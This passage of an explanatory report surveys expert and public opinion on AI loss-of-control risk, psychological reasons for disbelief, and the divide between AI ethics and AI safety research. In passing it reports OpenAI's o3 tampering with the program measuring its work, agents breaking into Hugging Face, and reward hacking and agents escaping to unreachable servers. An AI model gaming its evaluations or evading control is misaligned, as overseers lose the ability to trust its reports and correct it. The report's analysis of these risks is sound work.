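Many researchers still take misalignment seriously. Respondents to the same survey read a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want," and 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Respondents generally did not think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI, however, and 55% also said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.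 A researcher can hold all of these opinions by regarding misalignment as a real engineering problem that the public confuses with science fiction.

### What specialists in AI risk say

People who work on catastrophic risk give much higher probabilities. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in that field surveyed attendees, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%.

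The selection effect is severe. The organisers chose whom to invite from among people who work on preventing a catastrophe, and few people make a career of that if they think the catastrophe has almost no chance of happening. The 25% describes opinion within one part of the AI safety community, so it would be a mistake to quote it as what AI experts believe.

Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, the group leaned very slightly towards fewer resources for preventing a takeover by misaligned AI (−0.14 on a scale from −2 to 2). The question was about where extra effort should go, so someone could consider misaligned AI the greatest danger and still think that other dangers are more neglected. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI.

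A broader panel of specialists gave a more scattered answer. For MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, researchers questioned 272 experts from academia, industry, government and civil society over three rounds in late 2025. The experts could see one another's anonymous reasoning between rounds and revise their ratings. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports which of 24 risks they named among their top three concerns:

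| Risk | Share who put it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Centralisation of power | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of a shared sense of reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 21.6% |

The first three are mainly about what people do with AI. The last could belong to either worry, because criminals could use an ability to break into computers, and so could an AI agent that ignores its limits. The gaps are small, and each risk was a top concern for fewer than three in ten experts.

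The experts judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. They counted losses of over 100 billion US dollars as a catastrophe, a far lower threshold than extinction, so this figure can't be compared with AI Impacts' 10%.

### After the summer of 2026

The UCL survey and the latest AI Impacts survey date from 2024, when most people's experience of AI was still with chatbots and before agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. Some respondents who thought of AI as a tool then may think differently now.

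After the incidents, between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, most still thought the major risks came from how people might use AI and from its effects on society. But many also took loss of control seriously. Asked whether AI capable of improving itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 30.4% found this very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible and only 7.8% not at all plausible.

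With 103 respondents, even a perfectly random sample would have a margin of error of about 10 points. The results also can't show whether the incidents changed anyone's mind, because Cybernews has no earlier results to compare them with. AI Impacts is better able to measure a change because it has asked researchers almost the same questions in four waves, but its latest answers were already 19 months old when the agents got into Hugging Face.

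## Why does loss of control seem outlandish to many people?

Researchers and the public both worry more about what people do with AI than about AI acting on its own. Some people think loss of control is too far-fetched to worry about at all. Their disbelief has several explanations, not all of which are good reasons for it. People may reject a warning because they have noticed a flaw in it, but they may also reject a sound one because it frightens them.

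### What people who reject the idea say

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many well-known AI scientists signed it. In a survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. For a later study, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the organisation showed the statement to 1,101 new respondents and sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed by theme. One answer could fall under several themes.

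| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36.0% | "I think climate change is a closer problem." |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | "The risk of extinction from A.I. is overblown." |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | "It is unlikely to happen anytime soon." |
| People will control AI | 8.8% | "AI will always rely on humans." |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | "I think AI technology should be embraced." |
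| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% | "I don't think that AI can have consciousness." |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | "I think these people watch a little too many sci fi movies" |

People who gave the most common answer may take loss of control seriously and still put climate change first. Many others thought AI's present limits were reason enough not to worry. One couldn't get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take dictation reliably. Another had written a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and pointed out that we were still here 39 years later.

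The present limits of AI justify waiting only if AI will improve slowly, or if people could deal with the danger quickly once it appeared. Rethink Priorities found that many respondents defended neither assumption, though they may have held one of them. It also warns that people may not know the real causes of their opinions and may make up reasons afterwards, so a cause that hardly anyone mentioned could still matter.

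### A tool needs a user

A tool does nothing until somebody uses it, so people who picture AI as a tool will look for a human culprit when it causes harm, as they would if a hammer injured someone. A story about harm without a culprit seems incomplete to them. One respondent saw much more danger in governments using AI on their own people than in a rogue AI. Another thought the only safeguard needed was a way to tag people who used AI fraudulently.

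It is hard to tell how much disbelief in loss of control comes from seeing AI as a tool. Some of the AI experts in Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* saw it that way. But someone who already doubts that AI could escape control will naturally describe it as a tool, so this view may be a result of the disbelief.

One argument against loss of control is that AI only does what people program it to do. This is true of a pocket calculator but not of a trained model, because developers choose the training tasks and the scoring but do not write the model's behaviour line by line. For example, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the program that measured its work, although nobody programmed it to. One respondent reasoned that companies must be able to control exactly what AI does, because most of them can filter out illegal or sexual content. Filters are evidence of some control,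 but a company that can block certain answers from a chatbot still may not be able to predict everything an agent will do.

Another respondent didn't see why someone couldn't just shut off the computer. This is a much better objection. It is a short version of the checkpoints argument, and it holds for most current AI agents.

### Does talk of what AI "wants" put people off?

Engineers and journalists often say that a model "wants", "thinks" or "decides" something. A reader may take this as a claim that the machine is conscious, find that ridiculous, and dismiss warnings about loss of control as well. One respondent thought AI was unlikely to have a reason to take over "because they don't experience actual emotion."

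This objection to loss of control fails because a system can act protectively without having feelings, as a chess program does when it protects its queen without being afraid. Some people in the same category instead doubted AI's intelligence or independence. Those doubts are more relevant because they are about what a system can do.

Many critics of such language fear the opposite effect, that it makes people think AI is more capable than it is. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether it has any effect at all. They took published articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that picks what to show people on services such as Netflix, and edited each set into two versions with the same content. One version says that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they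 do", while the other says this of the mechanisms behind the models. The edits also changed who was acting, so that recommendation systems influence what people buy in one text, while companies use the systems to influence them in the other.

Each participant read one version and answered questions before and after reading it. On loss of control, for example, they rated how strongly they agreed that people may be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. They also ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for various harms. After excluding people who failed a reading test, the researchers had 815 responses, including 97 from a separate group that read warnings about AI.

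Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 3 in favour of "no effect" means the results were three times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it did. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured little or no effect on 12 of 13 measures, including loss of control and all three responsibility rankings. For language models alone, the result on loss of control was inconclusive.

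So changing a few verbs probably won't immediately make people more or less worried, though reading such language for years could. Because the edited articles were neutral explanations of the technology, the experiment also didn't test how people react to a warning that an AI may "want" to stay switched on.

### Do films make the idea harder to believe?

Many people's first ideas about AI come from films. *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018) quotes a study in which most participants described watching science fiction when asked what they thought of AI. They mentioned Skynet, the military computer in *Terminator*, and HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. According to *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), only 19% of respondents to a 2016 CBS News survey had seen none of several films about AI.

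Warnings about loss of control resemble a common science fiction plot. *Position* (2024), a paper criticising unscientific claims about AGI, summarises a study of 134 highly rated science fiction films. The study found a recurring plot in which people treat a self-aware machine as inferior, the machine wants to survive, and it threatens humanity with its superior mind and body. Someone who has watched this story many times may hear a real warning as another version of it.

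Still, only about ten of the 342 people who rejected the CAIS statement mentioned science fiction. Films could just as easily make people more worried. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* reports that when researchers in Britain asked people about eight common stories about AI, most of the stories produced more concern than excitement.

Writers choose film plots for their drama, so a fear of losing control of AI that comes only from films deserves distrust, but an argument that doesn't rely on films shouldn't be rejected for resembling one. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) argues that critics often attack film plots and even attribute them to writers who have disowned them. Skynet in the *Terminator* films is malevolent and sends killer robots after crowds, while serious writers on the risk emphasise AI that is indifferent to people. Each added detail, such as robot bodies,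 hatred or a war, also makes a story less probable, and an AI agent could keep running on a rented server where nobody can reach it without any of these.

### Nothing like it has happened

People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Nobody can remember an AI system that escaped for good. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) suggest that this habit and a lack of personal connection affect which AI risks people care about. They point out that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through several famous warnings about extinction, then rose in August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots.

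Events can change how people see a technology. McDaniels (1988), in *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power*, compared two small surveys taken just before and just after the reactor accident. After the accident, respondents dreaded nuclear power more and thought they knew more about the risk, but they rated it as less severe, so a catastrophe doesn't make a hazard look worse in every way.

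The absence of a past catastrophe is also a reason for doubt, though a limited one. If loss of control had a 10% chance of happening each year, the probability of ten years without it would be about 35%. At 1% a year, it would be about 90%. A decade without loss of control is therefore much stronger evidence against a high risk than against a low one. It is evidence only if the systems of the time could have escaped, so the decades before capable agents existed provide almost none.

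### Do people misjudge fast growth, or avoid thinking about death?

Trippenbach and colleagues propose two more psychological causes. One is that people underestimate exponential growth. Suppose an AI system can do tasks that take a person one hour, and the length of those tasks doubles every six months. After three years it can do 64-hour tasks. Someone who expects the length to grow by one hour every six months would predict seven-hour tasks.

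This could help explain why some people said "not yet", but it doesn't show that they were wrong, because growth often slows. If the doubling stopped after 18 months, the system would still be at eight hours after three years, and a prediction of seven would have been much closer than a prediction of 64. People who expect this particular growth to stop may have good evidence for their forecast, rather than a bias toward underestimating growth.

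The other proposed cause is that people avoid thinking about death. Trippenbach and colleagues rely on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their existing view of the world and push the reminder away. They think the title of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* might therefore attract attention and then lead most people to dismiss the message. If so, their disbelief would not come from any reason to think the message is false.

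But they base this argument on research into other subjects and did not test whether it applies to AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey at a Harvard University event about the same book, suggests the opposite. It reports answers from 89 people who attended a talk, a conversation and a question session in March 2026. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would end in extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the topic, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs, while 20% of the self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them.

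People who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title probably don't avoid thinking about death, and the event gave them arguments as well as a slogan. Their answers therefore don't refute the theory for everyone else, but they make it doubtful that mentioning everybody's death is enough to make most people stop listening.

### Should people believe a warning from a company that sells AI?

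When a company says its product might become powerful enough to escape control, sceptics may take the warning as advertising. Many people already distrust AI developers. In the June 2025 survey of five countries that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. Some researchers also distrust warnings from other sources, as the complaints in Scientific American about AI Impacts' funding showed.

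This is a good reason to give less weight to a company's claims when it offers no evidence for them. A firm may benefit if investors think its product is extraordinarily powerful, or if the rules it asks for are harder for smaller competitors to meet. But it also has reasons to play down danger, since a warning can scare off customers or attract regulators.

Distrust is a much weaker objection to evidence that others can check. METR counted o3's cheating in test runs, and the count doesn't depend on whether OpenAI's executives are sincere. Some of the best-known warnings also come from academics such as Yoshua Bengio. People who turn to experts instead will find enormous disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with LeCun, who thinks it is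 effectively zero. That disagreement is a reason to be unsure about the idea rather than to find it ridiculous.

It is unclear whether distrust causes much disbelief. Distrust was not among the main themes that Rethink Priorities found, but its survey asked about the CAIS statement, which came from a non-profit. A survey about a company's warning might have produced different answers. People can also believe a warning from someone they distrust, as many did when pollsters showed them Elon Musk's.

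### When is "that's absurd" a good argument?

A person may have none of these objections and still feel that machines escaping human control is too strange to be true. In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about advanced AI, tried to work out when that feeling is reliable. He uses "absurdity heuristic" to mean a rule of thumb by which people judge an event less probable the less it resembles what they consider typical. The rule usually works well. Eggs, for example, don't unscramble themselves, and heavy objects don't fall upwards.

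Yudkowsky describes three situations in which the rule turns into a bias:

- **People know the underlying law.** A helium balloon rises, which looks wrong if one has only seen things fall. Anyone who can calculate the forces on it should trust the calculation.
- **People have abstract evidence.** A statistical study may contradict what seems obvious, and they reject it because of how the result sounds.
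- **The surface pattern doesn't last.** Everyday life changes so much in fifty years that the future would usually look absurd to people in the present.

As an example of the first, he cites Lee de Forest, a radio pioneer accused of fraud in 1913. His accusers called it absurd to claim that a human voice would soon cross the Atlantic.

Loss of control clearly belongs to the third situation, since it is a claim about machines unlike any that people grew up with. It partly belongs to the second, because there are experiments and arguments to consider. It doesn't belong to the first, because instrumental convergence is far less settled than the physics of a balloon, and philosophers still dispute what follows from it.

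Yudkowsky goes too far when he says that over the last few centuries people would have predicted the future better by saying "I don't know" than by rejecting whatever sounded absurd. A reader objected in the comments that the absurd-sounding predictions we remember are the ones that came true. Suppose people in 1900 made 1,000 strange predictions and 20 of them came true. Someone who rejected them all would have been right 980 times, but anyone who remembers only the 20 successes would conclude that the rule always fails.

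Most strange predictions are false, so it is fair to give them a low probability at first, but that probability should change with the evidence. If 2% of such predictions come true, and we then find evidence that is ten times as likely if one of them is true as if it is false, the probability of that prediction rises to about 17%. *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a man who hears about evolution and finds it so absurd that he sees no need to think about it further. His mistake is to let his first impression settle the question. Even 2% would be a high probability for a disaster on the scale that some people fear from AI.

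### Why doesn't loss of control frighten people more?

Research on how people perceive other dangers makes this disbelief puzzling. In *Perception of risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed studies in which people rated hazards such as nuclear power, pesticides and bicycles on many scales. Two factors explained most of the differences between hazards. The first, dread, was high for hazards that seemed uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly. The second, unfamiliarity, was high for hazards that seemed new, invisible and poorly understood. Dread was the main predictor of how risky people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted it regulated. Losing control of a powerful AI system seems to have all of these qualities, so one would expect people to be terrified of it.

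Part of the answer may be that Slovic's scales were not designed to measure spontaneous worry. The people in his studies rated hazards that researchers presented to them, so the closest comparison is prompted concern. When pollsters ask Americans about AI threatening human survival, most say they are concerned. The puzzle is much greater for unprompted concern.

People may also perceive the risk differently from how it is described. The idea that AI could be uncontrollable adds to dread only if people believe it, and some of Rethink Priorities' respondents were sure that someone could always reprogram the AI. The danger is also unfamiliar in a technology that people already know, and a person who dictates text messages to Siri may find it hard to connect that experience with a catastrophe.

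AI's usefulness could also make loss of control seem less plausible. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) applies Slovic's approach to AI and notes that, in earlier research on other technologies, people tended to think the ones they found useful were also safer. If this holds for AI, people who use a chatbot for homework help every evening would find warnings about AI less convincing. This would be a poor reason for disbelief, because a product can be both useful and dangerous, like a car.

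Finally, public concern about a hazard depends partly on events and on the people who publicize them. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) sought to explain why risks that experts consider minor sometimes cause great public concern, and argued that psychological, social and cultural processes can strengthen or weaken the public response to a hazard. Chernobyl gave people pictures, victims and a place name to associate with nuclear accidents. Loss of control had no comparable event when most of the research in this section took place, and even the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 caused no deaths.

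These explanations are compatible, and the existing polls don't show how much each contributes. Researchers could test them better by asking people to rate loss of control and nuclear power on the same scales and to say how likely they think each disaster is. If people rated loss of control as dreadful but very unlikely, its image would not explain why it seems outlandish.

### Which warnings move people?

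Trippenbach and colleagues tried to find out which messages about AI would get people to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. They then surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling.

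Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and those about existential risk scored lowest overall. Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six.

Like any forced choice, this method only ranks the messages. A message could finish last even if everyone believed it, if they found the other 17 more compelling. The test therefore doesn't show that people think existential risk is outlandish. Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about a theme. One message, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real, considerably lowered the average for mental health.

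Concreteness seems to explain the results better than the idea that people avoid reminders of death. People can picture a bomb or a particular child more easily than the end of humanity. Weapons of mass destruction did better than existential risk, although both involve death on a huge scale, and participants in focus groups about children repeatedly brought up teenagers who had killed themselves.

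Trippenbach and colleagues openly wanted to mobilise the public. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage people on AI risk, and the others work for the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They believe AI could cause human extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want a message about extinction to fail. But they were also arguing for a campaign about jobs and children, and the test results support that strategy.

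A study by Hou and colleagues, who were not running a campaign, gives some independent evidence about the effect of warnings. In one session, a group of 97 people read excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing, and the evidence for both changes was very strong. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the reading made them more likely to believe that AI could escape control.

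### Do most people still find it outlandish?

Even in 2023, more than twice as many Americans agreed with the CAIS statement as disagreed with it. The autumn 2026 polls suggest that Americans who dismiss the risk outright are still a minority, and few researchers in the Cybernews survey ruled out a major risk from self-improving AI.

Most people are concerned about loss of control if asked, but they give it lower priority than other harms. The 2023 answers may already have shown why, since the most common reason for rejecting the statement was that other problems mattered more. Better AI has weakened some of the other objections, such as the one that Siri couldn't take dictation, but someone who put climate change first could still give the same answer today.

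## How did the researchers who study them come to work apart?

Many poll respondents worry about both social harm and loss of control, but the researchers who study these problems mostly belong to two communities, AI ethics and AI safety, each with its own meeting places and funders. The two communities grew out of different disciplines and never formed a single field, although people often call their separation a split. Their disagreements became a public quarrel only in 2023.

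### Wiener and Weizenbaum

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, wrote about both worries before either community existed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that, contrary to popular belief, machines can produce things that people haven't put into them. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, checkers programs that learned from past games could already beat the people who programmed them.

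Wiener thought a machine's speed could be as dangerous as its skill, because its operators might not understand what it was doing until it was too late to stop it. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt from unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine trained on war games could likewise win on points even though the country did not survive. Both examples are close to what researchers now call reward hacking.

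The 1960 essay names social consequences as one of its subjects but says little about them. Wiener had said more in 1950, when he predicted in *The Human Use of Human Beings* that automatic machinery would abruptly end the demand for purely repetitive factory work. According to Bynum's *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, Wiener began writing and lecturing on such questions soon after the Second World War. Later readers often remember only his concern about losing control of machines. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, for example, cites the 1960 essay for the idea that capable machines might come to dominate people.

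Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist also at MIT, focused on how society uses computers. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should not give computers certain jobs, such as a judge's or a therapist's, even if computers could do them. This objection applies even to a perfectly obedient machine, and it resembles what most people told Rutgers' pollsters fifty years later about parole decisions.

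### Two fields take shape

AI safety began with philosophers and writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that machines far more intelligent than people could turn out so well or so badly that researchers should work on controlling them in advance. In the history told by Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned such concerns into a technical programme. It named five problems:

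- preventing harmful side effects
- preventing reward hacking
- supervising work that is hard for people to check
- letting a system explore without causing accidents
- keeping it reliable in situations unlike its training

A machine-learning student could work on any of these without having an opinion about superintelligence.

AI ethics has other roots. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces it to research on biased algorithms, machine ethics, critical theory, and science and technology studies (the study of how society and technology shape each other). Its two main conferences, *AI, Ethics, and Society* and what is now called *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency*, both began in 2018. At the second, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru presented a test showing that commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph made far more errors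 on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

AI safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and much of its work appeared in preprints, blog posts and online forums. This let researchers publish quickly and ignore academic fashions, but it also kept them away from scholars who might have challenged their work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that they left behind academia's drawbacks and perhaps some of its strengths.

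In 2021 Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which warned about the environmental harm of ever larger language models, the prejudice in their training text, and readers' tendency to assume that fluent text shows understanding. Gebru and Mitchell had led Google's ethical AI team. Google objected to the paper before it was published, and Gebru left in December 2020. She says the company fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. Google fired Mitchell two months later. Gebru then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

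By the time ChatGPT was released in late 2022, many AI ethics researchers therefore saw language models as flawed products from companies that punished criticism, while many AI safety researchers saw them as an early sign of systems that people might not be able to control.

### The letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's March 2023 call for a six-month pause on AI training eventually gathered over 30,000 signatures. It mentioned social harm as well as loss of control. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reproduces a passage where the question of whether we should automate away all jobs, "including the fulfilling ones", comes just before the question of whether we should risk losing control of our civilization.

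The letter also cited *Stochastic Parrots* as support, which angered the researchers who wrote that paper. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Mitchell: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." She thought the letter's priorities suited the institute's supporters, who included Elon Musk. His foundation had given the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

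The four authors replied on 31 March in a statement published by DAIR (2023). They argued that AI's harms come from the people and companies that deploy it, and that talk of "powerful digital minds" shifts responsibility from the builders to the product. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their systems produce. They also called longtermism, roughly the view that people in the far future matter as much as people today, a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harm.

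The reply exaggerates when it claims that the letter addresses none of the ongoing harms. It lists the flood of synthetic media among those harms, but it also agrees with the letter's proposal for watermarks that would help people recognise such media. Both texts say that unelected technology leaders should not make these decisions alone. The reply would also give a say to people such as gig workers, artists whose work companies have taken, and those traumatised by filtering a model's outputs.

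The CAIS statement on extinction followed in May. It was a single sentence and did not mention jobs or bias. Goudarzi (2023) lists Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among its signatories. Their names made the warning harder for some readers to dismiss, but researchers who already distrusted the companies could see it as advertising.

Bristow and colleagues collected each side's complaints about the other. AI ethics researchers described AI safety as a cloistered group, mostly of highly educated white men, who assigned probabilities to catastrophes without evidence. AI safety researchers complained that they met with insults, such as comparisons with religion, instead of arguments, and some feared that working only on bias would be like rearranging the deck chairs on the *Titanic*. Feelings were strong enough that Bristow and colleagues withheld some references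 to protect individuals and did not name the people they thanked for help.

They consider both pictures stereotypes, but they also find two real disagreements. The first is factual. AI ethics researchers generally thought it very unlikely that AI would escape control in the foreseeable future. The second is moral. AI safety researchers tend to seek the greatest good for the greatest number, including future generations, whereas AI ethics researchers give priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. New evidence could narrow the first disagreement, but probably not the second.

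### Does it matter where the idea came from?

Gebru and Émile Torres developed the criticism of longtermism into a full argument in a 2024 paper. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces the paper as an explanation of why so many people want to build AGI. Gebru and Torres argue that much of the motivation comes from seven movements they group under the acronym "TESCREAL" (transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, rationalism, cosmism, effective altruism and longtermism), and that the values behind these movements go back to Anglo-American eugenics.

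Some AI safety researchers answered that the acronym lumps together separate ideas, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe. That seems right about the risk itself. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who helped found modern statistics, were eugenicists, and nobody rejects correlation for that reason. An idea's history is more relevant to the question of whose interests its supporters might overlook, though Bristow and colleagues note that the critics themselves are unsure how many AI developers hold the views in question.

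Gebru and Torres have a second argument that doesn't depend on history. Jaiswal (2025) summarises it in *The TESCREAL Bundle* as the claim that nobody can build a safe system whose uses are undefined. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what it has to carry, but a system meant to do everything has no such specification. Nancy Leveson, who works on system safety, could have made the same objection. Many AI safety researchers would accept it as a description of their problem but disagree with Gebru and Torres's remedy, which is for developers to stop pursuing AGI and build systems for defined tasks.

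### Money and community

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how AI safety became a community with shared beliefs. They describe effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk as its foundations, and they report that large amounts of capital flowed into it. They examine four ways in which members recruit newcomers and produce knowledge:

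- career advice and web forums
- forecasts about AI
- research papers
- prize competitions

A student might read a forum, get career advice from someone who also reads it, and enter a competition judged by other members of the community. At each step, the student learns which questions the community considers important. Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, adds that members have since spread through industry, academia and policy organisations, which keeps their ideas influential.

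The study describes how agreement can spread in a community, but a belief that spreads this way isn't necessarily wrong. AI ethics also has conferences, mentors and sympathetic funders, and DAIR started with money from large charitable foundations. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study other communities, so their work can't show whether AI safety is unusual. Their article and Gebru and Torres's both appeared in an openly critical special journal issue, which Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* describes.

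Separate funding gives researchers a reason to stay apart, because those who depend on a donor worried about extinction will find it easier to propose work on extinction. Many AI ethics researchers also think AI safety gets far more money and attention than their own field, though some people in AI safety dispute this. Neither of the two large publication studies of the fields measured funding, so how much it contributed to the separation is unknown.

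### Do researchers write papers only with their own side?

In the first of the two studies, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and kept 6,442 that contained suitable keywords and that a language model judged relevant. A paper counted as safety if it matched only safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", as ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias", and as mixed if it matched both. They then linked each pair of authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with just one paper.

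They report that 83.1% of these links join two people in the same field, and describe these people as exclusively focused on it. But this doesn't fit their own count of the authors in the network.

| Authors with two or more papers | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 1,233 | 27% |
| Ethics only | 1,003 | 22% |
| Both | 2,328 | 51% |

If Ana has written only about safety and Ben only about ethics, at least one of them will have worked on both once they write a paper together, whatever keywords it contains. Every co-authorship link between the fields must therefore involve someone who has worked on both. Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they classified these mixed authors, but they seem to have assigned each one to either safety or ethics. The percentages they give for each field match the overall 83.1% exactly if every link counts as safety–safety, ethics–ethics or safety–ethics.

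The result then means only that people who lean towards one field mostly write with others who lean the same way. Their figures imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between the two. If the same authors had chosen partners at random, about half of their links would still have stayed within a field. The clustering is well above that, but some of it comes from the method, since co-authors share a paper's keywords, which pushes them towards the same side. The 51% is also uncertain, because "testing" and "validation" count as safety keywords, and some authors may seem to have crossed over only because they used such words.

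Roytburg and Miller also say in their abstract that 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. The table behind this claim is of authors, not papers. Most researchers can be connected through a chain of co-authors, and the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains between safety and ethics. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so nearly all of the concentration comes from a few people having many co-authors, whatever they study.

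However, a randomly chosen ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. The 16.9% is still below the 21.5% expected if the labels were random.

### What do the papers say about the other field?

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) studied the content of papers rather than their authorship. They gathered 3,555 papers, half from the two ethics conferences and half from an earlier collection of AI safety papers and the output of 35 safety laboratories and researchers. After they excluded 19 papers with no full text available, a language model scored the remaining 3,536 from 1 to 4 on how seriously each engaged with the other field and on how far it combined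 the two fields' concerns.

| What the paper does | Papers |
|---|---|
| Ignores the other field or mentions it only in passing | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Sets the two fields' concerns side by side without much discussion | 72 |
| Engages with the other field and builds on both | 59 |
| Openly confronts the other field | 32 |

AI ethics papers make up 26 of the 32 confrontational papers, and AI safety papers make up 38 of the 59 that build on both fields. One confrontational argument is that people who fear losing control of AI assume that AI works, when many deployed systems don't.

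Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also list concerns and methods that appear almost entirely in one field:

| | AI ethics | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns | Racial disparities, facial recognition, software that manages workers, automated decisions that people can't appeal | Catastrophic risk, self-improving systems, collusion between AI systems, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour |
| Methods | Designing systems together with the people they affect; fairness measures that consider traits such as race and sex in combination | Tracing which parts of a model produce a behaviour; monitoring the reasoning a model writes out; imagining the world after AGI |

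Researchers in both fields study how to explain a model's behaviour, why benchmarks mislead, how people misuse AI and how a system could learn human values. They engage with each other's work most often on values. A bridging paper might take a safety method for training a model on people's preferences and discuss whose preferences it should use. None of the 59 bridging papers deals with making models robust against attack, but about a fifth of the papers that don't engage with the other field do.

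The classification is less exact than these numbers suggest. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked all 172 papers that the model first put in the three rare groups, but only 100 of the thousands it put in the largest group. If 2% of that group belonged elsewhere, the model would have misplaced about 67 papers, more than it found bridging the fields. Their own ratings at first agreed only moderately with the model's. They then read the model's reasons and changed their ratings where they found those reasons justified, so the higher agreement they report is not an independent check on the model.

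### Hostility or ordinary specialisation?

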